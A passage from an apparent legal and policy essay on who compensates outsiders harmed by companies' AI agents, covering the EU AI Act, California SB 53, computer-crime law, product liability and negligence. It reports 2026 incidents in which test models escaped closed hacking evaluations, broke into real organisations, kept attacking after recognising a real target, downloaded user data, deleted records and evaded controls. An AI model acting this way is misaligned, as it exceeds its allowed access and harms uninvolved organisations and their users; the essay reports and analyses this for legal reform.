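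The directive does not help with the price, where the experiments found most of the difference between strong and weak agents. It also does not help the candle maker, because candles are not food. The EU's general law on late payment sets a 60-day limit for contracts between businesses, but the parties can expressly agree to a longer period if it is not grossly unfair to the supplier. If the agent persuades her to accept 90 days, she may have to wait that long to be paid.

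## What protects strangers when an unreleased model acts outside its developer?

Few laws protect an organisation when an AI developer's unreleased model enters its systems. In 2026, models from four developers broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and the help those organisations received depended mostly on the developers' choices. The EU AI Act may exclude the tests, and US state laws on developers' internal use of models mainly address catastrophes. US computer-crime law requires intent, which is hard to establish when no human ordered the intrusion.

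This case is the furthest from a sale. The developer has not supplied the model to anyone, the affected organisation never chose to deal with the model, and the developer may not know that anything has happened.

### The 2026 incidents

All four developers were testing how well their models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in closed environments but reached real organisations. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents to the press (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026; Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

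| Developer | Outsiders affected | When it happened | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and accounts on four other services | July 2026 | Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations, and others in a fourth incident | From April 2026; the fourth in January | Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July and the fourth in September |
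| Meta | One company | By early August 2026 | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | May 2026 | Google confirmed it on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story |

The Hugging Face intrusion appears to have been the largest such incident. OpenAI's agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, it described another incident, in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

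In the most serious of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. So the outsiders include that company's users, who are even further removed from Anthropic. Another of the three incidents affected 15 systems that the model had not deliberately targeted, including one belonging to a security company.

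A model can take unauthorised actions during tests run by someone other than its developer. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had done this on the internet during the institute's testing (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

### Notice and redress

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it three days before OpenAI's security team noticed anything unusual. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but apparently not whose it was. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agent on 20 July.

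Most of the other organisations seem to have learned of the intrusions from the developer. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, up to three months after the events. A spokesperson declined to name the organisations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The fourth incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed a set that included this incident. In September, Anthropic reported that it had since searched roughly 481 million records, found no other case as severe, and notified everyone affected. The later search was thorough, but nobody outside the company could have done it or known it was necessary.

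Google contacted the companies its model had entered but made no public announcement. It did not think the incidents required one, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective would follow its investigation.

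The redress was mainly information and technical help. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it access to a restricted programme for defensive security work. Anthropic helped the two organisations it had reached to repair the damage. Neither company's first account mentions compensation.

Hugging Face may have wanted nothing more, since its chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. But it already worked with OpenAI on other matters, and its security team could reconstruct what had happened. A small firm with neither advantage would depend on the developer to disclose the intrusion and explain it correctly.

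A developer's first explanation can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour by its models. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. This gives outsiders a better account, but it happened because the developers agreed to it.

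### Pre-release testing under the AI Act

The AI Act's exclusion for pre-release testing could cover much of this conduct. The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the developers had planned closed tests and could argue that an accident doesn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. A court might reject that argument because the limit on the exclusion exists to protect people outside the laboratory, who face the same danger whether or not the developers meant the test to reach them.

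The exclusion also doesn't cover a model that the developer has already released, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, apparently had been. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a research model that will never be released, because its "pre-release" period could last forever. Like Pistillo, Kwon and Casper (2026) suggest in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal deployment also ends the exclusion. It would then stop covering a system once the developer's staff began using it for their ordinary work.

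Even if the Act applies, its rules for high-risk systems would add little, since an agent in a hacking test isn't doing anything on the high-risk list. The rules for general-purpose models are more relevant, especially the duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must manage risks throughout a model's life and report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model.

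These duties apply only if the model is within the Act's scope. For an unreleased model, that usually means relying on Recital 97 and showing that the model is part of a system in use. A model that has only run in tests may not qualify. Even if a model qualifies, the incident report goes to the authorities, so the organisation whose servers the model entered may not be told.

### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

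In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules with two US state laws and a federal bill. The table adds each law's position in December.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Internal use | What regulators learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model duties apply; the Commission can impose fines | Probably covered once the model is part of a system in use | A high-level safety framework and serious incidents; detailed reports only for models on the market |
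| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Expressly covered, for catastrophic risk | Confidential quarterly summaries; incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California, but only for models with a link to New York | Confidential quarterly summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a register of large developers |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A bill from September 2025 that has apparently not passed | Developers would have to cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment covers only external release | Code, data and model weights, on request |

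SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the number of hours or how much the company relies on the model. A developer could argue that a few days of testing are not extensive use, or are not use at all. The federal bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep a powerful model in-house for years without triggering its ban.

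Many of these rules assume that a company finishes a model, assesses it once and then releases it, but internal models can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, even though the company never considered any single change important enough to report. The EU Code ties reassessment to changes in what a model can do, which is better than a fixed date, but the provider still judges whether a change matters.

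The OpenAI incident shows another weakness in this approach, which is that a duty to reassess a model after a change helps only if someone recognises that it has changed. The agents had gained internet access that nobody had planned. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand its significance.

Officials lack information about internal models. A regulator normally establishes that it has authority over a company and then demands its records, but Kwon and Casper point out that with internal models, the regulator may need the records to establish its authority. The federal bill would let officials ask for a model's code and weights, but they would have to know whom to ask. New York's register will list developers but not the models they run internally. The summaries that both states require do not include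 the underlying test results, so officials cannot easily check them.

Kwon and Casper also argue that internal use sends no signals to the outside world. The 2026 incidents are a partial exception, since Hugging Face noticed an intruder before OpenAI did. But the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, and a regulator with only Hugging Face's evidence would not have known which developer to investigate.

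Closing these gaps could expose developers' legitimate trade secrets, and a central store of their test results would attract thieves. A broad definition of internal use could also burden ordinary research. Kwon and Casper reply that nuclear and drug regulators already inspect confidential work before anything reaches the public. This is a good precedent for inspection, but those regulators usually know which reactor or drug trial they are inspecting.

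### Catastrophic risk and ordinary harm

An internal-use law might do little for Hugging Face even if it were perfectly enforced. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The known harm to Hugging Face was far below this threshold.

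The duty to report incidents has a high threshold too. Most of SB 53's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's incident might qualify, because its agents evaded controls and communicated through channels the company had not authorised. Google's three incidents probably would not, so Google may have been right that it had no duty to announce them, at least under this law.

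Two reasonable arguments support the high threshold. An office that receives a report about every minor intrusion may miss a serious one. Precautions against catastrophe also protect outsiders from smaller harms. For example, if OpenAI isolates its test systems properly to prevent a disaster, its agents are less likely to enter anyone else's servers.

This overlap is weaker for other kinds of internal use. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to screen its own job applicants, and the model wrongly rejects a thousand of them. That harm isn't catastrophic, so the developer could comply fully with SB 53 without ever looking for the fault. The applicants would have to rely on employment and data protection law.

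### Intent in computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. It is less clear whether the same act is a crime when an AI agent does it.

According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to agents because the CFAA requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. An agent is not a legal person. The developer's staff are, but they intended the agent to attack a fictional company in a closed environment. The agent entered Hugging Face's systems without any human intending it to.

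A prosecutor could argue that a developer acts through its agent as an employer acts through its staff. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued anyway. If an employee had written down that they were doing this, it would be strong evidence of intent. But a court would first have to accept that a model can have intentions the law recognises, and that these count as the company's. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's exposure under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as an open question.

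The developer's knowledge may matter more in future. Before July 2026, a company could say it had not expected its agents to leave a test. A company that repeated the same mistakes after the disclosures would look reckless, but recklessness is still not the same as intending to access a particular system.

The intent requirement protects a company less if it orders the access. If the retailer tells its pricing agent to log in to a rival's private supplier portal with a borrowed password, the retailer intends the access, even if no employee logs in.

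One good reason to require intent in a criminal law is that, without it, someone who followed a broken link into a private database could be a criminal. Removing the requirement only for AI developers would avoid that problem, but prison would be a strange punishment for a badly configured test. Civil claims such as negligence may suit these accidents better.

One lawsuit may test a state version of the law. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face incident. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group alleges OpenAI violated California's computer-access law and asks the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It does not ask for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".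 California's law generally requires knowing access, so the group may face a similar problem to a federal prosecutor. An order barring such access would still help outsiders, because a court could punish OpenAI for breaking it.

### The FTC's inquiry and proposals in Congress

The FTC can act without proving that anyone meant to break into a computer, because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The investigation reportedly covers their safety controls for agents, their handling of consumer data and the incidents in which agents left their test environments. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News.

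The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that an agent's independence excuses its developer. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. His argument is persuasive when an agent follows its instructions, but less so here, because the developers told their agents to attack something else. The FTC would have a better argument by focusing on the developers' own conduct, such as running dangerous tests without checking whether the tests were connected to the internet.

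An FTC case could force developers to test more safely, and the subpoenas can obtain records that no affected organisation could demand. But the unfairness rule requires substantial injury to consumers, and most of the known targets were organisations. The company whose user data an Anthropic model downloaded may be the clearest link to consumers. An order to improve testing would also not necessarily make the developer pay for anyone's repairs.

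Congress has several proposals but has apparently passed none of them:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to shut down or slow dangerous models. They would also have to report incidents, and could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).
- A bipartisan House bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, as Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports.
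- Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

The first two could prevent some intrusions. Hawley's would most help an organisation that has already suffered one, if it doesn't require proof of intent. In early December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

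## Can an injured outsider recover damages?

An outsider has a good chance of recovering damages if a company's agent physically injures her, and some chance if it tells her something false that she relies on. If she loses only money or an opportunity, which is the main kind of harm the retailer's three agents cause, she will usually recover nothing unless a more specific law applies, such as a ban on discrimination.

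An injured outsider may be able to recover damages even if no one sold the agent. The EU's new product liability rules cover companies that build products for their own use. In the United States, strict product liability is mostly limited to sellers, but a company that didn't sell its agent can still be liable for negligence.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes it on manufacturers of defective products, including software. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.)

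Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". A company puts a product into service when it first uses the product in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has marketed it before. This definition of putting into service does not depend on the word "supply", as the AI Act's does.

Suppose the retailer builds an agent that steers its delivery robots, and a robot runs into a pedestrian. The retailer is the manufacturer, so the pedestrian can claim against it even though she bought nothing. If a vendor had supplied the finished robots, the vendor would be the manufacturer, and the retailer would normally be liable under the directive only if it had substantially modified them. The retailer therefore takes on more liability by building the agent than by buying finished robots.

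If a defect in the agent's licensed model caused the accident, the pedestrian could also claim against the model's developer. She could demand the full amount from either company, and no contract between them can reduce what they owe her.

**Which losses count.** Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is data with any professional use. According to the preamble, discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss (money someone loses without being injured or having their property damaged) should not trigger liability by themselves.

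The pedestrian can therefore claim the wages she loses while her leg heals, but an applicant who loses the same amount because the screening agent rejected her cannot claim it.

| Outsider | Loss | Can she or it claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian hit by a defective delivery robot | Broken leg and lost wages | Yes |
| Person whose family photos a defective agent deletes | Cost of restoring them | Yes, unless she can restore them for free |
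| Rejected applicant | A job | No, pure economic loss |
| Shopper who paid €20 extra for a lamp | €20 | No, pure economic loss |
| Self-employed photographer whom the agent drops | Income | No, pure economic loss |
| Candle maker that trades as a limited company | A better price | No, not a natural person |
| Platform whose servers an agent enters | Cost of the clean-up | No, not a natural person |

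The applicant might try to avoid the exclusion by claiming psychological harm, which counts as personal injury if it is medically recognised. But she would also have to show that the agent was defective. The directive defines a defect as a lack of safety rather than a lack of fitness for use, so a tool that ranks applicants badly may not be defective.

She may have a stronger claim under the GDPR, which the directive does not affect. The GDPR lets people claim compensation, including for distress, if a breach of its rules harmed them. If the retailer unlawfully automated her rejection, she could seek compensation, but to recover lost salary she would have to show that a lawful process would have given her the job.

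### Proof under the directive

The pedestrian has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The retailer holds most of the evidence, so under the directive, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the retailer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. According to the preamble, that can include documents the retailer has to compile for the purpose, which helps if its in-house team never wrote a manual.

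The court will presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- the retailer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which can include a rule on keeping logs;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Some cases will still be too technical for her to prove. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, whichever she shows to be likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The retailer can try to rebut all these presumptions.

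The retailer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. Manufacturers have another defence if the defect arose only after the product left their hands, but it does not cover defects in software they still control. An own-use agent never leaves its builder's control, so this defence does little to help the retailer. If a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, the European Union also expects it to remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

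An AI developer whose unreleased model escapes from a test could argue that it had not yet put the model into service. If the test ran in California, the model's first use in the European Union might be the intrusion, and a court would have to decide whether an intrusion counts as use.

Agents already in use before 9 December 2026 remain under the 1985 directive, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. The new rules will apply to an older agent once the company substantially modifies it, for example through an update. Because the new rules are a directive, injured people will also rely on the national laws that implement it, and some countries may pass those laws late.

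### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Losses that the product liability directive doesn't cover fall under national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. It covered claims by businesses as well as individuals, for any loss that national law already compensated. The Commission's examples included discrimination in recruitment that involved AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

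The EU's new rules on evidence therefore help the pedestrian, whose injury is easy to see, but not the applicant, whose case is harder to prove than almost anyone's. If the recruiter reads the top 50 applications and hires five people, an applicant kept out of the 50 by an error lost roughly a one-in-ten chance of a job. A court that compensates her only if she would probably have got the job will reject her claim. Some European courts compensate lost chances, but if this job was worth €5,000 more to her than the next best one, she would recover about €500, which would pay for very little legal work.

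### Strict liability in the United States

In the United States, the pedestrian's claim depends on whether the retailer bought its robots or built them. In most states, a company that sells or otherwise distributes defective products as part of its business is strictly liable for the injuries they cause, including injuries to bystanders. If a vendor sold the robots, she can sue the vendor without proving negligence. If the retailer built them for its own use, there was no sale, so she will generally have to prove negligence. In the EU, by contrast, building the robots makes the retailer strictly liable.

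She might have a strict liability claim against the developer that licensed the model to the retailer. She would have to persuade the court that the model is a product and that the defect was in the model rather than in the software the retailer wrote around it. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

Liability disclaimers are a common obstacle for people who buy software, but they do not affect the pedestrian, who never agreed to any terms. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that courts threw out the disclaimers that once came with physical goods, but that developers still disclaim all liability for software in their terms of service. Because the retailer did agree to such terms, it may be unable to recover from the model's developer what it has to pay her.

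Strict liability also applies to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, even when nothing is sold. In principle, this could cover a developer that tests hacking agents. But Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. If he is right, an injured outsider would have to sue for negligence instead.

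### From Winterbottom to MacPherson

Negligence law did not always protect people who had no contract with the careless company. In *Winterbottom v Wright*, an 1842 English case, a mail coach collapsed and permanently injured its driver. Wright had promised the Postmaster General to keep the coach in good repair, but the driver lost because Wright had made no such promise to him. One judge feared that otherwise every passenger, and even any passer-by, could sue when a coach overturned.

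New York's highest court took the opposite view in *MacPherson v Buick* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and the car threw him out when a wooden wheel crumbled. He had no contract with Buick, which had itself bought the wheel from another manufacturer. The court still held Buick responsible, because a car with a weak wheel is obviously dangerous, Buick knew that people other than the dealer would ride in it, and a reasonable inspection would have revealed the fault. Buick's duty came from the foreseeable danger, so MacPherson didn't need a contract with the company.

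In MacPherson v. Buick, Buick could not blame the wheel maker for a defect that Buick should have found itself. A company that builds an agent on a licensed model is in a similar position. For example, a retailer that connects a bought model to a fleet of robots probably could not blame the model's developer for a fault that the retailer should have found.

*MacPherson* still involved a sale, since Buick had sold the car to the dealer, but a negligence claim does not require one. A careless driver owes damages to a pedestrian he injures even though he has sold nothing, and a company that carelessly uses a dangerous agent is in much the same position.

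### How a claimant proves negligence

The claimant has to show that the company was careless, for example in testing, monitoring or safeguarding its agent. Axios notes that this is harder while norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Even so, Calo expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

A claimant does not always need to know what happened inside the AI, because a court may sometimes infer fault from the event alone. Anat Lior, another law professor, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. The same inference would help the pedestrian if the robot hit her on an empty pavement. It would not help the applicant, because employers properly reject most people who apply, so a rejection doesn't look like a malfunction.

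If a court does need to know how the system works, it can order the company to let the claimant examine it. The essay *when the machine decides liability* mentions a lawsuit on behalf of vulnerable patients in which a court did this. But the claimant first needs some evidence of her own to get through the early stages of the case.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" covers a company with its own in-house agent. The company can still argue that it was careful or that the harm was unforeseeable.

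AB 316 also leaves open how to divide liability when several companies' agents cause harm together. Srinivasan (2026) suggests that legislators could make each developer liable for the whole loss, divide it by fault, or presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible. Courts would also need logs of every handoff between agents, and identity standards that connect each agent to its developer, because they cannot divide fault without knowing which companies were involved.

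### Why lost money is different

The mail coach driver and MacPherson both suffered bodily injuries, but American courts usually do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, even if it was foreseeable. Although the rule has exceptions, it defeats many of the claims that outsiders might bring over a pricing, screening or negotiating agent.

The usual reason for the rule is that financial losses spread. If an agent knocks an online marketplace offline for a day, the marketplace loses sales, and so do its sellers, their couriers and the firm that prints the labels. One careless setting could lead to thousands of lawsuits. This is a serious worry about outages, but a much weaker reason to reject claims from the applicant or the candle maker, because the agent dealt with each of them individually and the retailer has a list of everyone in their position.

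An organisation whose servers an agent enters falls somewhere in between. Courts disagree about whether damaged data counts as damaged property. The organisation might instead sue for interference with its belongings, an old claim that some American courts have applied to unwanted traffic that slows a server. But that claim requires an intentional act, so it raises the same difficulty as computer-crime law when nobody at the company meant the agent to enter the servers.

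### When the agent says something false

People can sometimes recover purely financial losses if they relied on a careless false statement. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada on this basis in 2024, in a case about an agent that the airline used on its customers but never sold.

After his grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the airline tried to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

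The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so other courts do not have to follow it. But its reasoning is easy to apply to other cases, such as a negotiating agent that invents a rival's offer.

A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

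This matters to outsiders because a false summary can harm someone who was not using Google. Schneier mentions Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom Google's AI wrongly described as a sex offender. His lawsuit in Ontario is still under way. If courts there reason as the German court did, Google could not defend itself by arguing that readers should have checked other sources.

Schneier argues that companies should be as responsible for AI agents as for people they hire. Otherwise a company could replace its writers with a cheaper AI and also escape liability for mistakes. The argument is good, but these rulings deal with statements. A score that only recruiters see does not mislead the applicant, and a price of €60 for a lamp is not a false statement.

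### Is existing law enough?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, thinks it is too early for new laws on agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that, at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson said regulators should first use existing product liability and consumer protection law. In his view, Congress could consider new powers if those laws are insufficient, but it should not listen only to the leading AI companies about how they would like to be regulated.

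Others in the administration take a similar view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for Congress to wait before legislating. Courts have adapted general rules to new technology before, as in *MacPherson*, and a law written for the AI agents of 2026 might fit those of 2028 badly. Large companies can also shape new rules to suit themselves, as Ferguson warns.

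However, Ferguson's agency, the FTC, is of limited use to someone who wants damages. Only the FTC can enforce the statute it relies on, so a shopper or supplier cannot sue under it. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would be excellent evidence for an injured outsider who could obtain them.

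British regulators have also emphasised existing law. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, explains how current rules apply to personal AI agents, which people use for their own purposes. A letter to ministers from the DRCF (2026), dated 16 November, sets out the four regulators' expectations of firms that bring such agents to market. A company's in-house agent is neither personal nor on the market, so these documents offer little guidance on it.

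Britain's data protection regulator has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about their tests of agents, according to *AI agents* (Neely, 2026). One of its directors said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator has not found anyone in breach.

Britain is reviewing its liability rules. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation is open until 14 January 2027. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the October budget promised another consultation next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, the first formal commitment of this kind by a British government. The two consultations suggest that the government is not sure existing law is enough.

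Several legal writers think existing law is not enough. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published in the online journal Just Security on 2 December, identifies essential gaps in liability for agents, especially the liability of model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues in the same journal for changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Stanciuc reports that Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, also told Bloomberg that nobody might be legally responsible for an agent's act even if it would be a crime for a person to do it.

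The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ferguson and the British regulators are right that a company gets no exemption for using an AI. Their critics are also right that some injured people have nobody to sue, because the general law does not cover every harm an agent can cause. The second point matters more to an outsider who wants compensation.

Congress has begun to consider the legal gaps that concern hacking. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Both focus on developers, so they fit cases where an AI company lets its own model escape. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from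 both parties want civil and criminal liability for companies that use advanced models as well as for developers.

### Agents as employees

An employer normally has to pay for the harm its employees wrongfully cause while doing their jobs, even if the employer itself was careful. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed applying this rule to what he calls employed algorithms, which are algorithms that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from. The company would be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee.

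An in-house agent fits this definition very well. Nobody would need to ask who sold it, or which engineer should have noticed the fault.

An employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, which can depend on what the employee intended or knew. This makes the rule difficult to apply to AI. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions and would judge them by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. The people and companies that design and deploy the AI would be responsible for meeting the standard. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company should not owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a human with an AI.

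The two ideas work well together. Suppose an agent breaks into a stranger's database during a test. A court would ask whether a reasonable security tester would have stopped on seeing signs that the target was real. If so, the developer would have to pay damages, even though none of its staff intended the intrusion. The developer would probably have trouble arguing that the agent had gone far beyond its job. Employers are often not liable when an employee acts for his own purposes, but they usually are when he does his assigned work badly, and an agent that attacks the wrong target is still doing the task its developer set.

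Neither proposal would help much with purely financial losses. A human buyer commits no wrong by bargaining hard with the candle maker, so an agent wouldn't either.

### How partial liability weakens care

A company that pays for only part of the harm its agent causes has less reason to prevent that harm. Suppose the retailer uses an agent to monitor prices on small websites, and the agent sometimes takes a site offline by sending too many requests. The retailer can choose among four levels of care.

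| Precautions | Yearly cost to the retailer | Expected loss to website owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Speed limit on requests | €20,000 | €100,000 | €120,000 |
| Speed limit and monitoring | €50,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Speed limit, monitoring and staff approval of each visit | €110,000 | €30,000 | €140,000 |

The third option is best overall, because it has the lowest total. Staff approval would spend another €60,000 to prevent €20,000 of harm.

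But the retailer counts only what it expects to pay. It will choose the option with the lowest *C* + *sL*, where *C* is the cost of its precautions, *L* is the owners' expected loss and *s* is the share of that loss the retailer has to compensate.

| Share the retailer pays | Its cheapest option | Cost to the retailer | Loss to website owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Speed limit and monitoring | €100,000 | €50,000 |
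| 50% | Speed limit | €70,000 | €100,000 |
| 10% | None | €20,000 | €200,000 |

Adding monitoring to the speed limit costs another €30,000 and prevents another €50,000 of harm, so the retailer pays for it only if its share of the harm is above 60%. If its share is below 20%, it doesn't set the speed limit either.

The retailer could realistically pay for only a small share of the losses. If half the website owners find out whose agent it was, and a fifth of those sue and win, the retailer pays for 10%. If the law does not compensate lost sales at all, the retailer pays nothing. Bad publicity might still make it careful, but only if people learn that the agent was the retailer's.

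These figures assume strict liability. Negligence can work better if everyone knows what reasonable care is. If courts define it as a speed limit and monitoring, a retailer that uses both owes the owners nothing, and its total cost is €50,000. If it used only the speed limit and had to pay half the owners' loss, its cost would be €70,000. It therefore chooses the best option, which is to use both, and would do so whenever it would otherwise have to pay more than 30% of the loss.

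But negligence also makes the share smaller, because the owners have to prove what the retailer failed to do. Courts have also not yet settled what counts as reasonable care for an agent. Congress faces this trade-off in choosing between two bills. Trahan's would make claims easier to win, while the Hawley–Murphy bill would reward careful developers but leave courts to work out what careful means.

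Courts could also make up for missing claims by increasing the damages. If only one owner in ten recovers, awarding each successful owner ten times her loss would make the retailer pay for all the owners' losses. American courts sometimes award punitive damages, though usually for much worse conduct than a missing speed limit. European courts mostly award only the actual loss.

Larger awards could also discourage companies from looking for faults, because a test that reveals a problem can become evidence against them. The EU directive partly deals with this by letting courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, but a company that never tested its agent has no results to withhold.

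## Would a duty triggered by effects on outsiders work better?

A duty triggered by effects could protect outsiders whom other triggers miss, such as a dependent supplier or the owner of a website that an agent overloads. It would also be harder to apply, because a company knows when it sells an agent or switches one on but can only estimate whom the agent will affect and how badly. It would therefore probably work best to start the company's duties when it begins using the agent and let the likely effects determine how much it has to do.

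The EU AI Act does something similar for the uses on its high-risk list, and its preamble includes an effects test for some general-purpose models used internally. The Council of Europe, Canada and South Korea have based rules more directly on effects, but none of those rules would help the people affected by the retailer's agents much.

### The Council of Europe's human rights test

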